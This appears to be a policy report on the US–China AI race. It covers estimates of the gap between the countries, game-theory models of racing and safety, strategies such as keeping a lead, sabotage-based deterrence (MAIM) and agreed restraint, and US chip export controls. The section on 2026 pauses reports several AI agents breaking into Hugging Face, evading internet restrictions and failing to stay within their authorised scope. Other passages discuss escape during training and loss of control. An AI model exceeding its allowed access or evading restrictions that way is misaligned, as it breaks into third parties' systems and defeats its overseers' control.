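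During a halt, Chinese developers could reach the American frontier by copying, but they would then have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on their own resources. With those alone, they would start 4 + 6.5 = 10.5 months behind, so they would overtake after 10.5 months and finish the year six weeks ahead instead of eight months ahead.

| American lead at the start | After a one-year halt, by subtraction | Allowing for following |
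|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China leads by 8 months | China leads by 1.5 months |
| 7 months | China leads by 5 months | US leads by up to 1.5 months |
| 9 months (with unreleased models) | China leads by 3 months | US leads by up to 3.5 months |

The last column is marked "up to" because copying could bring China level well before the year ended. The column also assumes that China's own resources would carry it forward as fast as the American frontier moved before the halt. China would move more slowly if it had too few chips, and could move faster if its models began to do much of the research. IFP based its 6.5-month figure on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, and a two-month error would change the winner in the middle row.

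ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. The calculation supports that conclusion, but it does not show that slowing down for a year is safe. It is most useful for the earlier illustration of a halt, in which engineers gave China a 60% chance of overtaking if it carried on. That estimate is too high if they reached it by subtraction.

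Delaying releases is a different policy from halting research. If American developers spent six more months testing each new model before releasing it, their own research would continue and Chinese developers would wait six months longer for something to copy, so the balance between them might hardly change.

### A model of racing and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition could lead developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

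A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.8, and the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That brings an 80% chance of disaster, but the team prefers a 20% chance of a good outcome to no chance. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety until the other team would gain nothing by undercutting it. This happens at 0.3, the size of the leader's advantage in capability, and the chance of disaster is then 70%.

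With enmity at 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.6 and still win. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to undercut. The chance of disaster drops to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer.

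The next table shows a surprising effect of information on the average chance of disaster for two teams, each randomly assigned a capability from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| Both | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about its position in the race has little reason to cut safety precautions, because a small cut will certainly make its AI more dangerous but probably will not change who wins. If the team knows it is slightly behind, it can see exactly which cut would give it the lead. This is a problem for governments, because the gap estimates above give them this kind of knowledge.

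This does not always hold, though. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, so that safety cuts matter more relative to skill, and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. Knowing only their own capability is then more dangerous than knowing neither, but learning each other's as well reduces the risk. The model also omits the important possibility that teams that can see each other's work could agree to slow down together. I would not treat it as a reason to stop publishing test results.

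### Why better safety research might not help

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows that research can make a technology safer yet increase the overall danger, because states may deploy the technology sooner or take less care with it.

Suppose a government that is behind in the race will deploy a system only if the chance of disaster is below 20%. The chance is now 30%, so the government waits. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 15%, and the government deploys. The research has raised the risk from zero to 15%. If the government had been willing to deploy at 30%, the same research would have halved the risk.

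The effect therefore depends on whether fear of an accident was holding the government back. If a government thinks its rival is about to win, that fear may not restrain it much, and safety research then reduces the risk as intended. The result is a reason to combine safety research with rules on deployment, but a weak reason to do less research, because a government that takes the risk anyway would then have less protection against an accident.

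### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The conduct of AI developers gives some support to the race model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost exactly how the leader behaves in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the size of its lead limits how safe it can be.

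The competitors that put pressure on Anthropic are mostly American, however. Tom's Hardware reports that on one widely used index the best Anthropic model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. A domestic rule that bound all the American developers at once would therefore remove much of the competitive pressure on safety, whatever China does.

The events of the following summer fit the model less well. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause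 after another agent got around its internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In the race model, nobody with close rivals would do this. One explanation is that the model has only two outcomes, success and a disaster that everyone shares. When a real developer's agents break into another company, that developer alone faces investigations, lost customers and possible lawsuits. Small accidents can therefore make a company careful even when it is racing, as long as it gets caught and bears the damage itself.

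That is only somewhat encouraging. The pauses came after the incidents, and the ones with known lengths lasted weeks. They show that a developer can stop for two weeks when it is in the news. Nobody has yet seen one stop for six months because of a danger that has not hurt anyone, which is the case a pause pledge was meant to cover.

### The China argument against regulation

Politicians and companies also use the race as a reason not to regulate at all. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said it was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. OpenAI warned the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". David Sacks, who has also backed the idea of a slowdown, made the same argument, saying that every month counts because the American lead is only six to nine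 months.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by giving up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this belief makes sense only if the lead gained from deregulation lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

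On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that permanently gave up its safety rules would get only a brief advantage. But a percentage gap has the weakness already described. The American lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never dropped below four. No single American model stays ahead for long, but the country has kept its lead by continually producing new ones, and Sacks can reply that this is a good reason not to slow down.

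Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty, and cites companies that say good governance has streamlined their work. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Car exhaust rules may have helped create Tesla, as he suggests, but this does not show that requiring a licence for large training runs would speed up AI. The claim is more convincing for rules that cost companies little, such as incident reporting.

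Abiri's third and best point is about what happens when a country develops AI without oversight. He argues that it makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the knowledge to build biological weapons in the medium term, and may deploy systems it cannot control in the long term. These harms cross borders, and winning the race would not protect a country from those its own model causes.

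His argument also has a weakness. If abilities spread within months, American rules on American developers also provide only months of protection, because a Chinese open-weight model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards will soon be available to anyone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested. Domestic rules are still worth having for dangers that come from the most advanced models, such as agents that escape during training, but preventing misuse also requires help from other countries.

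Qian, a researcher at GovAI, objects to the China argument for a different reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard the same argument from several people and asked them how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer.

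She suggests that the worry is partly psychological, because people keep finding Chinese advantages that have little to do with frontier models. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, yet people cite the researchers who went home. They also cite China's vast stores of data, though developers in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet, since only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse.

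The race model helps clarify their disagreement. Amodei is right that a bigger lead allows more safety, but in the model the leader uses its lead to work on safety. If American officials respond to every extra month of lead by wanting another, the lead does not improve safety. Companies also have a commercial interest in the argument. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. These policies may still be good, but anyone who supports them to make time for safety should ask for a specific size of lead at which the slowdown would begin.

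### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that China is running the same race. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan described Chinese national programmes with a different emphasis. The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to use AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services.

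The documents largely support his view. The headline targets in the AI Plus guidelines, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines set no date for artificial general intelligence. The 2017 plan also calls for a system to supervise and assess the safety of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a government that wants speed regardless of the consequences.

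But the same plan set a goal for China to reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. A planner in Washington can fairly call that a race. Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. And Beijing publishes plans partly to show local officials and companies what it will reward, so those plans are unlikely to reveal a secret programme.

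At most, these documents show that China's government has put more public effort into spreading AI through its economy than into beating the United States to a particular model. This makes Beijing less likely to respond to an American slowdown by speeding up, but it doesn't mean Beijing would probably slow down too. Neither government looked willing to do so in October 2026, according to El Financiero. A country that mainly wants useful AI in its factories also has no obvious reason to stop improving it because a competitor has.

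## Choosing a strategy: keep a lead, deter, or agree on restraint

A government has to decide how to treat a rival even when it cannot tell whether that rival is racing. It can try to stay ahead, threaten to wreck the rival's most dangerous projects, or negotiate limits for both sides. Some scholars think all three policies are based on an exaggerated view of the value of being first.

The choice of strategy depends largely on what one expects AI to become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will gain overwhelming power over the rest. The second expects people to lose control of such a system. The third expects AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power. The first two camps largely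 agree about how powerful AI will be but disagree about whether its builders could control it.

### Keeping a lead

The case for keeping a lead starts with intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems do AI research without human help. Suppose a country reaches this point four months before its rival, and its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made 40 months of progress at the old pace. If the leader can turn that progress into weapons or missile defences that its rival cannot counter, it has a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could therefore decide the contest. But a rival whose spies stole the leader's model would close most of the gap at once.

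The White House adopted the goal of keeping a lead in AI in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan aims to speed up innovation, build more American infrastructure, and lead in international diplomacy and security. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had gone further, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead partly for safety. In his plan, it would get ahead, then use some of its lead to slow down and work on safety during recursive self-improvement. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

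In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that Washington would use its lead this way. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' goals. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not start a war to prevent its own defeat. An American monopoly could restrain a foreign dictator, but it could just as easily help one in the United States.

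Aschenbrenner argues that China, knowing it could not win a war, would prefer generous terms to a last-ditch attack. But those terms depend on a promise that nobody could enforce. A state about to become unstoppable could promise not to interfere in China's affairs and change its mind a year later. If China shares Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence can do, it has the most reason to attack just before the other state becomes unstoppable.

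These objections apply to a bid for lasting dominance. A country can want a modest lead for simpler reasons, such as finding flaws in its own software before a rival does.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a bid for monopoly because they expect rivals to resist it, and a moratorium because they expect rivals to cheat. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) instead.

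1. Each state watches the other's AI projects, through spies and, if possible, inspections.
2. It tells the other which activities would provoke sabotage, above all an intelligence recursion.
3. If it sees such an activity, it begins with covert sabotage. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.
4. Because both states expect this, neither makes a bid for dominance.

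MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to take revenge afterwards. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

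### Seeing the rival's project

A state cannot stop a forbidden project it does not know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph, can matter as much as chips and data centres. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had surprised them. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false evidence that it is behind.

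Most alarms about forbidden projects could be false even if spies detect most of the real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that spies would detect 80% of such projects but also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless ones. In 1,000 cases, the 50 forbidden projects would produce 40 alarms and the 950 harmless ones would produce 95, so only about 30% of alarms would be right. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about 80% would be right.

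Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see. It would have to threaten something else to get its inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not create the visibility problem, but an official with sabotage plans ready is more likely to act on a false alarm than one without them.

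### Agreeing what is forbidden

Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that developers will reach this point gradually, handing over a little more work each month, so a rival will never be able to identify the day they crossed the line. Ordinary progress also moves developers toward the line, because a model that is good at programming is usually good at AI research too. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

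Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated AI research happens out of sight on a company's own computers, which weakens the comparison. It is also unclear how much the generals' warning has helped protect the grid.

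The two sides also disagree about timing. Abecassis worries that a recursion could be over before anyone responded, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Months would probably be enough for spies to report and a president to decide. To be safe, Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute. Those are easier to watch, but forbidding them would delay many of AI's benefits and turn MAIM into something close to the moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues rejected.

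### Being able to disrupt it

Frontier AI development looks easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, that security at most developers is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. If saboteurs corrupt a training run, the developer can return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither side stopped the other. He admits this is a limited sample.

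How well the threat of delay deters a state depends on how much the state stands to gain. Say superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, the project costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *p*. The state will give up only if (1 − *p*)*V* is less than *C*. If *V* is 100 and *C* is 1, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time. If the rival also threatens wider attacks that would do 50 worth of damage to the state whether or not the sabotage works, any probability above 49% is enough. A threat against the project alone is therefore weak when the potential gain is enormous, and adding a threat of war makes it much stronger. Abecassis makes the same point without the arithmetic, and warns that the wider threat carries far more risk of uncontrolled escalation.

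Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised the related objection that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if the state does try, because it will have to spend money on protection instead of research, and the effort will reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it doesn't show that MAIM would prevent one.

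MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if developers protected themselves well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Yet developers need strong security to prevent theft of their model weights, and many of the same measures would also keep saboteurs out.

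### Limiting escalation

MAIM's supporters hope to control escalation by starting with small attacks, which give the other side a chance to back down, and by building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.

Small attacks work as warnings only if the target knows who carried them out and why. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker. Covert sabotage that looks like a technical fault may delay a project, but the rival government will not recognize it as a warning.

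The comparison with Iran is also too reassuring, because Iran has no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's activity that looks harmless, which makes the threat less believable. But they add that Washington did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible recursion might frighten a government just as much. AI Frontiers describes how that fear could lead each side to strike first because it expects the other to.

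Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for tensions that superintelligence would cause anyway. Their argument is persuasive as a prediction, since a government that expected a rival to gain total power would surely consider sabotage. The best parts of MAIM as a policy are the ones that reduce surprise, such as talks about red lines and inspections of data centres. States can adopt those without threatening to attack anyone.

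### Surviving an attack

Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose missiles were safe in submarines did not have to fire them at the first warning. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could survive an attack would have less to fear from a rival, and the rival would gain less by attacking.

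This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to be exposed. Resilience is the better policy if AGI brings a large but survivable advantage. If it brings total power, an American effort to make the country's projects invulnerable would give Beijing a reason to attack before the work was finished. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in RAND's collection on the AGI race, gives some grounds for thinking the advantage would be survivable. He argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

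### Agreed restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. On the racers' own assumptions, the more powerful superintelligence would be, the more dangerous the race is. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, other states have a reason to attack before it is finished. If it is powerful enough to defeat armies, it may also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control. And if its makers do keep control, a few of them could use it against their own country's democracy.

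Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. On loss of control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They argue that even people who think these fears are probably unfounded should take them seriously, because being wrong could mean human extinction. This is a good reason to want restraint, but it doesn't show that any particular agreement would hold.

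The usual objection to agreeing on restraint is that a rival would sign and then cheat. Whether a government would gain by cheating depends on what it expects from racing alone, as this table of illustrative payoffs shows.

| The government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 if it expects to control its AI, 2 if it does not | 1 |

A government that expects to control its AI does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement without inspections would collapse. A government that fears losing control prefers to hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If that likelihood is *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which are equal when *q* is one half. Evidence that AI is hard to control would therefore help diplomacy if both governments believed it and each knew that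 the other did. Without that shared belief, an agreement depends on verification.

Even with verification, restraint would only buy time. Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Other countries matter too. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, although most presumably lack the compute to compete at the frontier today.

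For these reasons they are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if other agreements failed. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety research can lead a cautious government to deploy sooner, as the previous section showed, but sharing it does not depend on the rival keeping a promise.

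Some supporters of restraint also accept attacks as a way to enforce it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. The main difference from MAIM is that the states would agree on the rule before anyone enforced it. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that deterrence will lead to inspections and enforceable agreements, so the two camps are closer than their criticism of each other suggests.

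### Spreading AI through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies past industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that rose were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, not necessarily those that invented them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine-based production across many industries. A government that follows Ding would put less effort into beating its rival to the next AI model and more into training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

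Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also counts the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 10 from AI and loses 4 to such harm is worse off than one that gains 8 and loses 1. According to RAND's summary of the paper, even a modest advantage in managing risk could let a country that didn't reach advanced AI first pull ahead later. Safety rules would then help a country compete. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* reports similar advice from Mazarr, who wants governments to build AI skills across society and use AI to cut bureaucracy. By this standard, China's AI Plus targets are a more serious challenge to the United States than the latest Chinese model.

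The history may be a poor guide if AI automates research. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, which gave other countries time to catch up, but AI systems that build better AI systems might not allow that time. Defenders of the diffusion view can answer that even the best designs must go through procurement and production before they change anything. This argument is strong for missiles and factories but weaker for cyberattacks, which don't require a factory.

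### The beliefs behind each strategy

A government can combine some of these strategies. Spreading AI through the economy goes well with keeping a modest lead, and shared safety research fits with almost any strategy. Others conflict. A state that announces a bid for dominance will struggle to convince its rival that it wants restraint, and one that makes its data centres invulnerable cannot also rely on MAIM. The table gives the beliefs that would make each strategy reasonable.

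| Strategy | Being first | Control of the AI | The rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a decisive lead | Gives lasting power over others | The leader can keep control if it has a few months to spare | Cannot steal the lead or attack in time |
| Deter by sabotage | Gives lasting power over others | Uncertain, which makes a rival's project more threatening | Has a project that others can see and disrupt, and would back down before a war |
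| Survive attacks | Gives an advantage that others can withstand | Possible with care | Attacks only if it expects to gain a lot |
| Agree on restraint | Is not worth the danger of getting there | Nobody can count on it yet | Shares this fear, or cannot cheat without detection |
| Spread AI through the economy | Matters less than wide use | Failures are costly, but a prepared country can recover | Competes mainly through its economy |

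## Controlling exports of AI chips

A government might keep the best AI chips from a rival to stay ahead of it, to gain time for safety work, or to have something to offer later in exchange for the rival's restraint. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022 for a shifting mix of these reasons, and it changed the rules again in November 2026.

### How a chip control works

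An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or persons. For chips, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Define the item. Officials need a property that they can measure and that a manufacturer cannot easily design around.
2. Name the barred users. A list of companies goes out of date as soon as someone registers a new one, so US rules also cover every company with its headquarters in certain countries.
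3. Name the barred uses, because a harmless buyer can put a chip to a harmful use.
4. Decide who gets a licence. BIS can presume that it will refuse, presume that it will approve, or judge each application case by case. It can also exempt sales that worry it less.
5. Enforce the rule through sellers' records, visits to buyers, fines and prosecutions.
6. Measure how many chips the rival still gets and what it does with them. Then return to the definition, because manufacturers and buyers will have adapted to it.

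These rules can bind a data centre in Malaysia because they still apply to a chip after it is exported. The owner may need a licence to send the chip to another foreign country or to change its use without moving it. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwanese factories, but US rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Such a chip stays under US control even after it is built into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

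### From October 2022 to the H200

The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new rules also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been going through third parties. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the processing power of the H100, a leading chip of the time, but plenty of fast memory. This made it weak for training models but good for running them.

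In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere. It exempted 18 allies and partners, as well as small purchases, and capped what many other countries could receive. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

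Policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. The administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed by August to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power, for a 25% share of the revenue. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the current policy as a presumption of denial, with a limited case-by-case route for less powerful chips. On 20 November 2026 Trump said that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

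### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country, for example by sending work over the internet to a chip in Malaysia. On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a new rule that it said would stop companies from getting around the chip controls this way (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which means that BIS takes public comments after the rule is in force, in this case until 19 January 2027.

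Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted places are Macau and more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

- A company counts as Chinese if it, or the parent company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered.
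- BIS adds up the computing power at linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if the only link is digital.
- The rule looks past the direct customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it also applies when the data centre's customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.
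- It applies after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts serving restricted customers above the limit, even if it took no part in the original sale.

According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), however, the rule applies only to chips that have left the country, so its text does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The US government can monitor those chips more easily, but they are just as useful for training a model.

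### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS takes the greatest number of these steps that a chip can do per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step contains two operations, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

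An H100 can do about 494.75 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Without the bit length in the formula, the same chip would have two different TPPs.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence. The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for other chips.

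| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP measures only calculation, so the H100 and H200 have the same TPP even though the H200 has more and faster memory, which helps it run large models. The limit is therefore looser for customers who mainly want to run models.

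DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 757 chips, the same run would take about five months. The limit therefore allows training a model of that size, but training one that needed ten times as much computation would be very slow. The limit is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that a single customer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

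A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. This would work well for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. It would not help much with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites could make them count as "linked".

### Customer checks, five countries and an exemption

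Under the rule, a chip seller has to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to say or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a reason to be open about their customers, which is sensible when the government has few inspectors abroad. But an honest operator may not know who is behind a broker that rents a thousand chips and resells the time.

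The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. That exemption covers only the five-country requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds that the remote access limit has no exception for data centres that American companies run.

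The main exemption from the remote access limit is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. The chips must be used only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption by requiring operators serving such systems to get a licence after 90 days.

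BIS will judge applications under the new controls case by case, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient depending on who judges them. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at CFR who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish.

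### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed that would extend BIS's powers to cloud computing. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed a new law.

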